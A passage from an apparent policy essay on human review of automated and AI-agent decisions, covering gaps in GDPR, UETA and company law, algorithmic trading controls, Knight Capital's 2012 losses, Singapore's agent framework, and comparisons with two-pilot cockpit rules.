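Nearly all these laws protect the person a decision is about, such as a borrower, driver or packer. They contain little about AI that trades, negotiates, writes code or runs part of a business on someone's behalf, although competition may end human review of that work sooner than in decisions about people.

Suppose a furniture maker tells an AI agent to buy timber. The agent exchanges 300 offers with suppliers' agents in a minute and signs a contract. If a human buyer had to spend 20 seconds approving each offer, the negotiation would take 100 minutes, and a rival might buy the timber first. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because the GDPR protects only people and the suppliers are companies. The AI Act does not list buying timber as a high-risk use, and Colorado's law covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans.

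Contract law expressly allows for such agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters wanted to prevent companies from escaping ordinary online orders by saying that no employee had seen them. The rule now applies equally to contracts made by agents that can bargain over price, quality and delivery.

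The gap is reasonable because the furniture maker bears most of the loss if the timber agent overpays, and so will check the agent when checking is worthwhile. A borrower who is wrongly refused, by contrast, has no control over the lender's software. But delegates can also harm other people. An agent that writes code may leave a weakness that exposes thousands of customers' data, and the company that deployed it may not pay for all the damage.

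Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every company director to be a natural person, and Britain requires each company to have at least one human director. A principal could satisfy these rules and still let an agent run the business from day to day. The director answers for the company, but the rules don't require her to read each decision, so she can become a token reviewer for the entire firm.

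The rules for financial trading come closest to a minimum suited to fast software. Since 2018, the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to set limits in advance, to monitor their systems in real time with alerts that arrive within five seconds, and to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The rules don't require a person to approve each trade.

The failure of Knight Capital, an American broker, shows why speed matters. On 1 August 2012 a faulty update made its software send millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. At that rate, it would have lost about $123 million in the 12 minutes that the clerks in the loan examples take for a review. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. People were available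 to intervene, but they lacked an alarm they would recognise and a clear procedure for stopping the system.

Legal scholars have begun to ask what should replace step-by-step review. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt compares AI agents with human employees and brokers, whom the law usually controls through incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work well on agents that act very quickly and at great scale, and whose reasoning is hard to interpret. Like the clerk with 72 seconds per file, a person monitoring such an agent has too little time to review its decisions, and the agent may act before her review begins.

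In January 2026 Singapore's media and technology regulator published a governance framework for AI agents. It advises companies to limit what an agent can access and to require human approval before important steps, such as actions that cannot be undone. It also warns about automation bias. Under this advice, the furniture maker could let its agent bargain freely but have a buyer approve any contract above €50,000. This keeps most of the speed, because the buyer reads one contract instead of 300 offers.

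But the framework is voluntary, so it does not stop the race. A competitor can set its limit at €500,000, or have no limit, and sign while the buyer is still reading. A law could set one minimum for everyone, but lawmakers would have to choose the limit for thousands of kinds of transactions. They would also have to stop companies from splitting a large contract into many small ones.

### Two pilots in the cockpit

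Airlines have kept to a strict minimum number of pilots for decades, despite heavy pressure to cut costs. European and American rules require at least two pilots on large passenger jets, although software flies the aircraft for most of a journey. On long flights, airlines often carry three or four pilots so that some can rest.

The minimum has fallen before. Many airliners once needed a third crew member, a flight engineer, to manage the engines and other systems. As automation took over that work, manufacturers designed cockpits for two. American pilots' unions objected, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two people could fly the new aircraft safely. Airlines dropped the engineer legally, because regulators accepted a minimum of two for the new type of aircraft, and every airline that bought it could use the smaller crew.

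Manufacturers and airlines have since looked at "extended minimum crew operations", in which one pilot stays at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. If this removed one pilot, paid €200 an hour, from a 12-hour flight with 300 passengers, the airline would save €2,400. That is €8 per passenger, the same as the assumed cost of reviewing one loan application. A rival that could lawfully do this would have a real price advantage.

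In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a study it had commissioned on leaving one pilot at the controls. The study concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two. A pilot alone at the controls might fall ill or asleep, and has nobody to catch a mistake. A colleague woken in an emergency may need several minutes to think clearly. Toilet breaks are also a safety problem. The two-pilot minimum remains in place, and EASA is now studying how smarter cockpits could support two pilots.

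The agency required those who wanted to remove the pilot to show that safety would not suffer. Green argues for a similar burden of proof on keeping humans involved, under which an agency would have to show that its reviewers help before relying on them. Most laws on automated decisions require neither, so a lender can drop its clerks without showing that the remaining process is as good, or keep them without showing that they catch errors.

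The pilot rule is also much easier to enforce. Two manufacturers, Airbus and Boeing, make most large airliners, and regulators approve each design for a minimum crew before any airline can fly it. An airline cannot remove a pilot quietly, because colleagues, airport staff and air traffic controllers would notice. By contrast, thousands of lenders and employers write or buy their own systems, change them often, and review decisions where nobody outside can see.

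International standards make it harder for an airline to avoid one country's rules by moving to another. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards that national regulators apply, and a country can keep out foreign airlines it considers unsafe. A government that allowed flights with one pilot would gain little if its airlines could not land elsewhere. No equivalent body sets a minimum for human review of loan decisions or dismissals, and a country that drops its own rule rarely loses access to other markets.

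Aviation tests pilots because counting them, like counting clerks, does not show whether they are paying attention. Airline pilots in Europe normally have a check every six months, usually in a simulator where an examiner makes engines or instruments fail. Planting wrong recommendations among a clerk's files applies the same idea, but airlines are required to test their pilots, and a pilot who fails cannot fly passengers until she passes.

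Airlines and lenders differ most in the consequences they face for errors. When a crew makes a fatal mistake, the pilots usually die with their passengers, investigators publish a report, and the airline may not survive. A lender that wrongly refuses someone usually hears nothing more about it. Airlines might therefore keep two pilots for some time even without a law, while lenders have much less reason to keep their clerks.
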